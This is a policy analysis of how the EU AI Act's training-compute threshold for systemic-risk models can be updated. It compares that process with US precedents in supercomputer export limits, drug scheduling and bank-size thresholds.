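To change the threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows changes in only one direction. It can also add benchmarks, and has said in a question-and-answer document that it might introduce additional thresholds. Under a separate power, it can update the criteria in Annex XIII.

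Article 97, reproduced in *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, limits these powers. The Commission received them for five years from 1 August 2024. They renew automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke them at any time, though delegated acts already in force stay in force. Before adopting an act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by national governments. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

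If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would be off by a factor of only about 1.6 after a three-month veto period. It would be off by much more after a US rulemaking that takes a year and a half, although the Commission also needs time to prepare its proposal.

The Commission benefits when the legislators do nothing. A delegated act takes effect unless they object, and the Commission's power to adopt such acts continues unless they end it. Under a sunset clause, an American agency's power would instead end unless the legislature renewed it.

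### Is a tenfold change too political to delegate?

The legislators could not have given the Commission unlimited power. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) reserves the "essential elements" of a law for the legislators and requires them to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any delegation.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in Case C-355/10, Parliament v Council, in 2012. The Council had used an executive power under the EU's border law to adopt sea patrol rules that let border guards stop and search ships and detain the people on board. The Court annulled the rules because granting such powers meant weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for legislators, and because the powers could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. It also held that legislators can't decide for themselves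 what is essential, since judges must be able to review the question on objective grounds. The explicit grant of power in Article 51(3) therefore doesn't guarantee that every use of it is lawful. In the United States, an explicit grant would rebut most of a challenger's case.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a challenger could argue that this trades public safety against companies' costs, the kind of weighing that the Court reserved for legislators. Some governments do see it in those terms: France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, the change would also roughly halve the number of models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

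The challenger could also cite a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that questions such as which models to cover are difficult to answer "from a purely scientific perspective", because the answers also depend on the regulation's goals.

The Commission could reply that legislators made the main choice when they wrote the standard in Article 3(64). The threshold is only evidence that a model meets the standard, so moving it mostly changes who has to prove what. The Commission could still designate a model below 10^26, and a developer whose model is above it could still argue that the model doesn't meet the standard. A new threshold would create no new duty, whereas the border rules gave guards powers over people that the original law had not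 settled.

The Commission probably has the better argument if it can show that the frontier has moved. If it raised the threshold mainly to spare European start-ups, a challenger could more simply argue that Article 51(3) allows changes only to reflect the state of the art. The Commission also could not use a delegated act to make the category target the "most dangerous" models instead of the "most advanced", because the Act itself determines what the threshold should track.

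### Guidelines that nobody can veto

The threshold of 10^25 matters only if a model is general-purpose in the first place, and the Commission drew that line, at 10^23 operations, in its guidelines and without a delegated act. Legislators had given a rough basis for this number in the Act's preamble, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model reaches the number with

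10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens

or about 17 trillion, which the Commission considers typical of models trained on large amounts of data.

Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission later raised it to 10^23, explaining that its examples below that level came from academics and research non-profits and so didn't represent the models the Act was meant to cover. This tenfold increase changed the scope of a law without a vote in Parliament or the Council, although either could block the same change to the Act's higher threshold.

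The guidelines also settle when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it. The Act has no test for this. The Commission's test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. Suppose a firm spends 5 × 10^24 operations, or about $7 million, on modifying Model B:

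- If it knows Model B's training compute, the line is a third of 2 × 10^26, or about 6.7 × 10^25, and the firm is far below it.
- If it has no way of knowing, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the firm has all the duties of a developer whose model poses systemic risk.

The firm's legal position can therefore depend on what Model B's developer chooses to publish. The one-third rule also underweights reinforcement learning, as other compute counts do.

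The guidelines have a fair claim to legitimacy for a text that no elected body approved. The Commission gave reasons, took comments for a month and showed a draft to the national governments. It allows exceptions in both directions, so a model below 10^23 counts if it is unusually general. But few companies will want to challenge the Commission's reading in court when it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It also published the guidelines only 15 days before the duties began to apply. Lenhart and colleagues add that the Commission never explains "competently" in the guidelines, even though the Act covers only models that can perform a wide range of tasks competently.

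This form suits questions such as how to count operations. The one-third rule is harder to justify, because it determines which companies have duties where the legislators left a gap. A delegated act would have been better if the Act had authorised one for this purpose.

### A power the Commission hasn't used

In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would tell governments in September about its plans to update the 10^25 threshold. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended other parts of the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's copy of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and as of early December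 there is no public sign of a delegated act to change it.

In more than two years, the Commission has not used its quick procedure to change the threshold, while the legislators have passed an amending law. A power to update a definition quickly is of little use if officials hesitate to use it, and lobbying from several directions gives them good reason to.

There is no public sign of a designation or a successful rebuttal either, though outsiders might not learn of one. The Commission must publish a list of models in the category, subject to trade secrets, but Article 52 does not require it to publish its decisions on rebuttals. Its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred first tool.

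The Joint Research Centre has published advice on the threshold by outside experts, which it has not adopted as its own position. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and think 10^25 covers too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. When models trained with less compute match the abilities of earlier leading models, the experts would rather use other tools, such as designation, than lower the threshold and cover all the older models again.

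If the Commission had taken this advice in 2025, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been below the threshold, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one. This makes its delay look wiser in hindsight than it probably was. Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, and they warned that the threshold might have to fall if efficiency began to grow faster.

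A second study for the Centre, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, proposes a way to measure high-impact capabilities directly. A developer runs its model on a set of public tests and takes a weighted average of the scores. A statistical method sets the weights by finding the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences among existing models. The model has high-impact capabilities if its average at least matches that of a reference model. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference but left the actual choice to the regulator, and it recommends updating the tests and the reference every six months.

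With a recent reference model, this method would show that Model B is out of date. It could easily miss Model A, because the four tests in the worked example cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and a model with ordinary scores on them could still be excellent at hacking. Choosing the reference model also raises the same problem as choosing the threshold, since a weaker reference model brings in more companies.

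### Compared with an American agency

EU legislators can stop a new threshold more easily than members of Congress can stop an agency's rule, because either Parliament or the Council can do it alone. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled out vetoes by a single chamber in INS v. Chadha (1983), so both chambers must pass a resolution, and either the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Presidents would seldom sign a resolution against a rule their own administration had just written. EU legislators also don't need the Commission's consent to revoke its power to change the threshold, while Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to revoke an agency's power.

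The Commission is further from voters than an American agency. Americans elect the president who controls the agency, while the Commission's members are nominated by national governments and approved by Parliament. A European voter who dislikes the threshold therefore has to work through a member of Parliament or a national election fought over other issues. The Commission usually takes public feedback on a draft delegated act for four weeks, but unlike an American agency, it has no general duty to answer every significant objection. The experts it must consult represent national governments, so France and Germany get an early hearing that a hospital or a small developer doesn't.

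These checks also apply only when the Commission proposes a change. Parliament can then reject a threshold of 10^26, for example, but it can't substitute 3 × 10^25. The Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025), but Article 51 sets no date for reviewing the compute threshold. Legislators could fix this by requiring the Commission to publish a decision on the threshold every six months, with reasons, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged.

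## Earlier laws that divided the same work

The Commission has had its power over the EU threshold for little more than two years, and no American agency has a comparable power yet. There is a longer record for three older US laws, in which Congress set lists of dangerous drugs (1970), a speed threshold for exported computers (1997) and a size threshold for banks (2010). In each law, Congress let someone else decide part of what the law would cover.

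### Supercomputers: seven new limits in nine years

The closest precedent is US export controls on fast computers, which also used a limit based on operations, but per second instead of in total. From 1991, US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Companies needed a licence to export fast computers to many countries, because buyers might use them to design nuclear weapons. The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

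In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. For the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, it set a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. According to the Stanford University study it relied on, machines of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that officials could not explain why they had then chosen 2,000 for military buyers. Sellers now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and 17 computers soon went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

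Congress reacted in November 1997 by writing the figure of 2,000 MTOPS into law. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a faster computer to a third-tier country, and if any of five agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could change the number without Congress's approval, but only after sending it a report and waiting 180 days. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lists what the report must cover: whether other countries sell such computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

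The limits for third-tier countries then rose quickly:

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS, civilian buyers) | Notice needed above (MTOPS) | Notice level took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | None | |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
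| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

Because of the waiting period, some of these levels were out of date when they took effect. The notice level of 12,500 took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after the administration had announced that it should be 28,000. The delay also affected Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, which in 1999 was too fast for the old limit while the higher one was not yet in force. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, Apple could not sell the computer in 50 countries and ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified it as a weapon.

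Clinton (2000), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Digital Computer Exports*, asked for a wait of 30 days, and that October Congress cut it to 60. The gain can be estimated. By August 2000 the processors in ordinary computers had become sixteen times as fast in about four and a half years, or roughly 1.85 times as fast each year. Over a 180-day wait, the right limit would therefore move by a factor of

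1.85^(180/365) ≈ 1.35

If AI training becomes six times as efficient each year, a threshold meant to track ability drifts just as far in 60 days:

6^(60/365) ≈ 1.34

So the shortened wait would do about as much harm to an AI threshold as the original one did to the computer limit.

### What the computer limit was supposed to track

The 1997 law required the President to consider military usefulness. But the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) reported that the security agencies could find "no definitive line" between computers that were useful to a military and those that were not. The administration set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because machines up to that speed were on sale everywhere.

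Older machines were still just as useful to weapons designers. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO describes, found that India and Pakistan might be able to use computers of just 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their nuclear programmes. By raising the limit to keep up with the market, the administration had in effect changed its aim from withholding useful machines to withholding only those it could still control. That may have been sensible, since an unenforceable limit offers no protection, but it was a policy choice that officials presented as a technical update. An agency told to keep a compute threshold "current" could also change policy this way.

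The duty to report to Congress did little to prevent this. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the move to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry coalition. The President's report named ten manufacturers that would be selling computers of that speed by early 2002. When GAO contacted them, only one was making such a machine. The report also contained little analysis of military uses. GAO had criticised the two reports from 2000 on similar grounds, and it criticised another in 2006. All the changes took effect anyway, because the law set no penalty for a bad report. The reports did at least give auditors claims to check, which a secret definition would not.

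### When the measure fails

The main problem with MTOPS was that it rated one machine at a time, so a buyer could link many slower computers into a cluster without needing a licence for any of them. Raising or lowering the limit could not fix this. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the measure "outdated and invalid" and reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000. In 1995, the Stanford study had already judged MTOPS a poor basis for controls.

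In January 2001 the Clinton administration concluded that it no longer had an effective way to control computer hardware. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) said the administration would prefer to remove most of the controls, but that the 1997 law required it to keep using MTOPS. The administration raised the limit to 85,000 and asked Congress to repeal the relevant parts of the law. In May 2003 the House voted against repeal by 217 to 207. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, and a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster could not do everything a single supercomputer could.

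A new measure, adjusted peak performance, replaced MTOPS in 2006. It multiplies a computer's maximum rate of high-precision arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, which are built for scientific work, and by 0.3 for all others. President Bush notified Congress in February of a new level of 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, and the change took effect on 24 April. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought that Congress might need to approve a new measure. Bush instead used his power to set a new "level", although the previous administration had read the same law as requiring MTOPS. The 2024 edition of the U.S. Code still prints the original 2,000 MTOPS.

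The new formula ranks single machines better but still leaves out most clusters. Based on examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a Cray supercomputer with 1,024 processors scores about 1.6, more than twice the limit. The same number of equally fast processors in 256 ordinary servers connected with standard cables would score about 0.006, because the formula counts only one server.

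Presidents changed the number seven times between 1993 and 2002, but it took more than ten years after the Stanford study to replace the measure itself. Training compute has a similar weakness, since developers can also reach the same ability through distillation and reinforcement learning. An agency that may change only the number of operations, as under the FRONTIER Act, would probably also be left with an outdated measure.

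Congress has also written a poor definition into law without giving anyone an easy way to replace it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 1992 law on home copying of music, which Congress wrote expecting digital tape recorders to become ubiquitous. The law's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the player, and acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

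The supercomputer comparison has limits. Export controls become pointless when a foreign company sells an equally good machine, but a duty to publish a safety plan still does some good if a foreign rival has no such duty. More importantly, after 1993 presidents only ever raised the computer limit, which pleased the companies that had asked for it. A compute threshold that tracks danger has to fall as training gets more efficient, and newly covered companies will fight that. How quickly presidents raised the limit is therefore weak evidence that an agency would lower a threshold as readily.

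### Drugs: add first, confirm later

In the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, Congress created five schedules of drugs, from the most to the least restricted. It wrote the initial list for each schedule and the criteria for placing drugs on it, such as a drug's potential for abuse and whether it has an accepted medical use. The Attorney General may issue regulations to add a drug, move it to another schedule or remove it, and has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

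The Controlled Substances Act assigns the scientific evaluation of a drug and the decision to control it to different departments. Before starting the ordinary procedure for controlling a drug, the Attorney General must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. The department's scientific findings bind the Attorney General, who may not control a drug if the department recommends against it. A frontier-model law could give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same role, so that an official could not cover a model as dangerous after the center had found that it wasn't.

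The ordinary procedure for scheduling a drug took six to twelve months or more, and underground chemists could evade it by slightly altering a molecule. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily put a new drug in the strictest schedule, on 30 days' notice, if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The order lasted a year and could be extended by six months. Congress has since lengthened the order to two years and the possible extension to one year.

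Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who had made a stimulant called Euphoria, challenged their convictions, arguing that Congress had delegated too much power and that the official who prosecutes crimes should not also define them. In Touby v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that the statute meaningfully limited the Attorney General's discretion, and that the separation of powers concerns how power is divided between branches, not within one. Under that reasoning, a federal version of the power that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have had a good chance in court, though Justice Gorsuch's later dissent in Gundy takes a stricter view of delegation.

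A similar power would suit Model A, the cheap model with the dangerous hacking ability. An agency could cover it by temporary order within weeks, without lowering the threshold for everyone else. It could then test the model properly while the order was in force, and confirm the order or let it lapse. The expiry date would protect the developer if the agency was wrong.

The agency can also use a temporary order to give legislators time to act. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class, including many that nobody had tested. Congress extended the order several times and made the control permanent in July 2025. The temporary control lasted more than seven years, but it meant chemists could not legally sell new variants while Congress debated.

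Congress took another approach in 1986, with a law that treats a substance as controlled if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. The "similar or greater performance" clause in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 is much like this test. The 1986 law covers new products automatically, but experts on each side argue in court about what counts as "similar", and a defendant may learn the answer only at trial.

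Under the drug laws, loosening controls on a drug takes much longer than imposing them. Congress put marijuana in the strictest schedule in 1970. Campaigners petitioned to move it in 1972, and the Justice Department first proposed a less strict schedule in 2024. If AI law worked this way, the outdated Model B could stay covered long after anyone was worried about it. If every classification expired unless the agency renewed it and gave reasons, the agency would have to justify keeping a model covered, rather than others having to argue for its removal.

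The comparison is weakest on testing. A laboratory can test a chemical once and rely on the result for years because the chemical stays the same, while a model's abilities can keep changing after the test. The DEA also usually acts after people have begun to abuse a drug, whereas frontier-model laws are meant to prevent the first disaster.

### Banks: a fixed line and a band of discretion

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wrote the size threshold for stricter bank supervision into statute. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set it at $50 billion in assets for bank holding companies. Those at or above the threshold faced requirements such as annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for a few of the requirements if a council of regulators recommended it, but only Congress could raise it for the main ones.

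Many people soon thought the line was too low, because it covered regional banks whose failure would not threaten the whole system. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be better. Congress raised the line to $250 billion in May 2018, eight years after setting it. It also let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter rules to a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets if doing so would reduce risks to financial stability or help keep the bank sound.

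The Federal Reserve used this discretion in 2019 to put most banks in the band under its mildest set of enhanced rules. Silicon Valley Bank later entered the band, as its assets grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It failed in March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Because of long phase-in periods, it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, slow supervisors and the looser rules. Defenders of the 2018 act mostly blame the supervisors.

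Congress had stopped the law from covering too much and given the regulator a way to keep it from covering too little, but the regulator made little use of it. The European Commission has so far been just as slow to use its power over the AI Act's threshold. In an AI law, a band might work better with the default reversed, so that a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is covered unless the agency gives reasons to exempt it.

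Dodd-Frank used a different method for insurers and other financial companies that are not banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up of the heads of the main financial regulators and an insurance expert, could designate a company for Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. A designation needed two-thirds of the votes, including the Treasury Secretary's. The Council's power resembles the European Commission's power to designate a model below the EU threshold, and it can cover a dangerous company that a size test would miss.

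The council designated four companies. MetLife, an insurer, entered the final stage of review in July 2013, and the council designated it in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation because the council had departed from its own guidance without explaining why and had not considered the cost to MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, under a new president. The council released the other three companies between 2016 and October 2018, after which no company was designated.

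Those procedures protected MetLife from a poorly reasoned decision. But the review and lawsuit took 32 months, and a frontier model could be obsolete in that time. If an agency had to designate AI models one at a time, a developer could release a successor before the agency finished reviewing the first. Designating the developer instead would avoid this if the duties also covered its later models.

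### Speed, lobbying and who took the blame

The drug law allowed the fastest correction, with 30 days' notice, and the bank law the slowest, at eight years. But each law was fast in only one direction. The DEA adds drugs much more quickly than it releases them, while presidents raised the computer limit repeatedly and never lowered it. Officials tend to use their power in the direction that brings them less trouble. A drug official gets more blame for a deadly new drug than for an unnecessary restriction, while a president who keeps an outdated export limit gets complaints from computer companies. An official who is allowed but not required to change a compute threshold will therefore probably change it in only one direction or not at all, which is another reason to require regular decisions.

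Companies lobbied over these thresholds whether the executive branch or Congress set them. In 1999, 79 members of Congress urged President Clinton to loosen the computer limits, RFE/RL reported, and an official said the administration was "basically doing" what they had asked. In 2015, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive urged the Senate to raise the $50 billion threshold.

Ordinary people sometimes stopped a change as well. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the ban, dozens of members of Congress objected, and the agency withdrew its plan in October. Kratom users knew that the ban would affect them. A proposal to raise a compute threshold is unlikely to provoke a similar protest, because future victims of a cyberattack would not know that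 the change affects them.

An automatic formula would give lobbyists fewer occasions to ask for a change. Officials considered one for the computer limits in 1999 but rejected it, according to the Arms Control Association. It would have avoided several rounds of reports and waiting, but it would also have kept raising the limits based on a measure that was becoming less meaningful.

Recorded votes made it only somewhat easier to assign blame. The Senate passed the 2018 bank act by 67 votes to 31 and the House by 258 to 159, so anyone could look up who had supported the higher threshold. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed, legislators who had voted for the act could say that the Federal Reserve had been free to apply stricter rules, and the Federal Reserve could say that Congress had told it to regulate banks of that size less strictly. Because they shared power, each could blame the other,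 which is Schoenbrod's complaint about delegation. It is clearer who made a decision about drugs, because the DEA must publish each order under its own name.

Bank size is also much easier to regulate than AI capability. Banks report their assets every quarter and auditors check the figures, while AI developers seldom publish their training compute. A bank that grows by 5% a year takes about 14 years to double. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls sixfold a year, it halves in less than five months. Congress could leave the $50 billion line unchanged for eight years and have too many regional banks under strict rules. An AI compute threshold left unchanged for that long would be wrong by a factor of more than a million.
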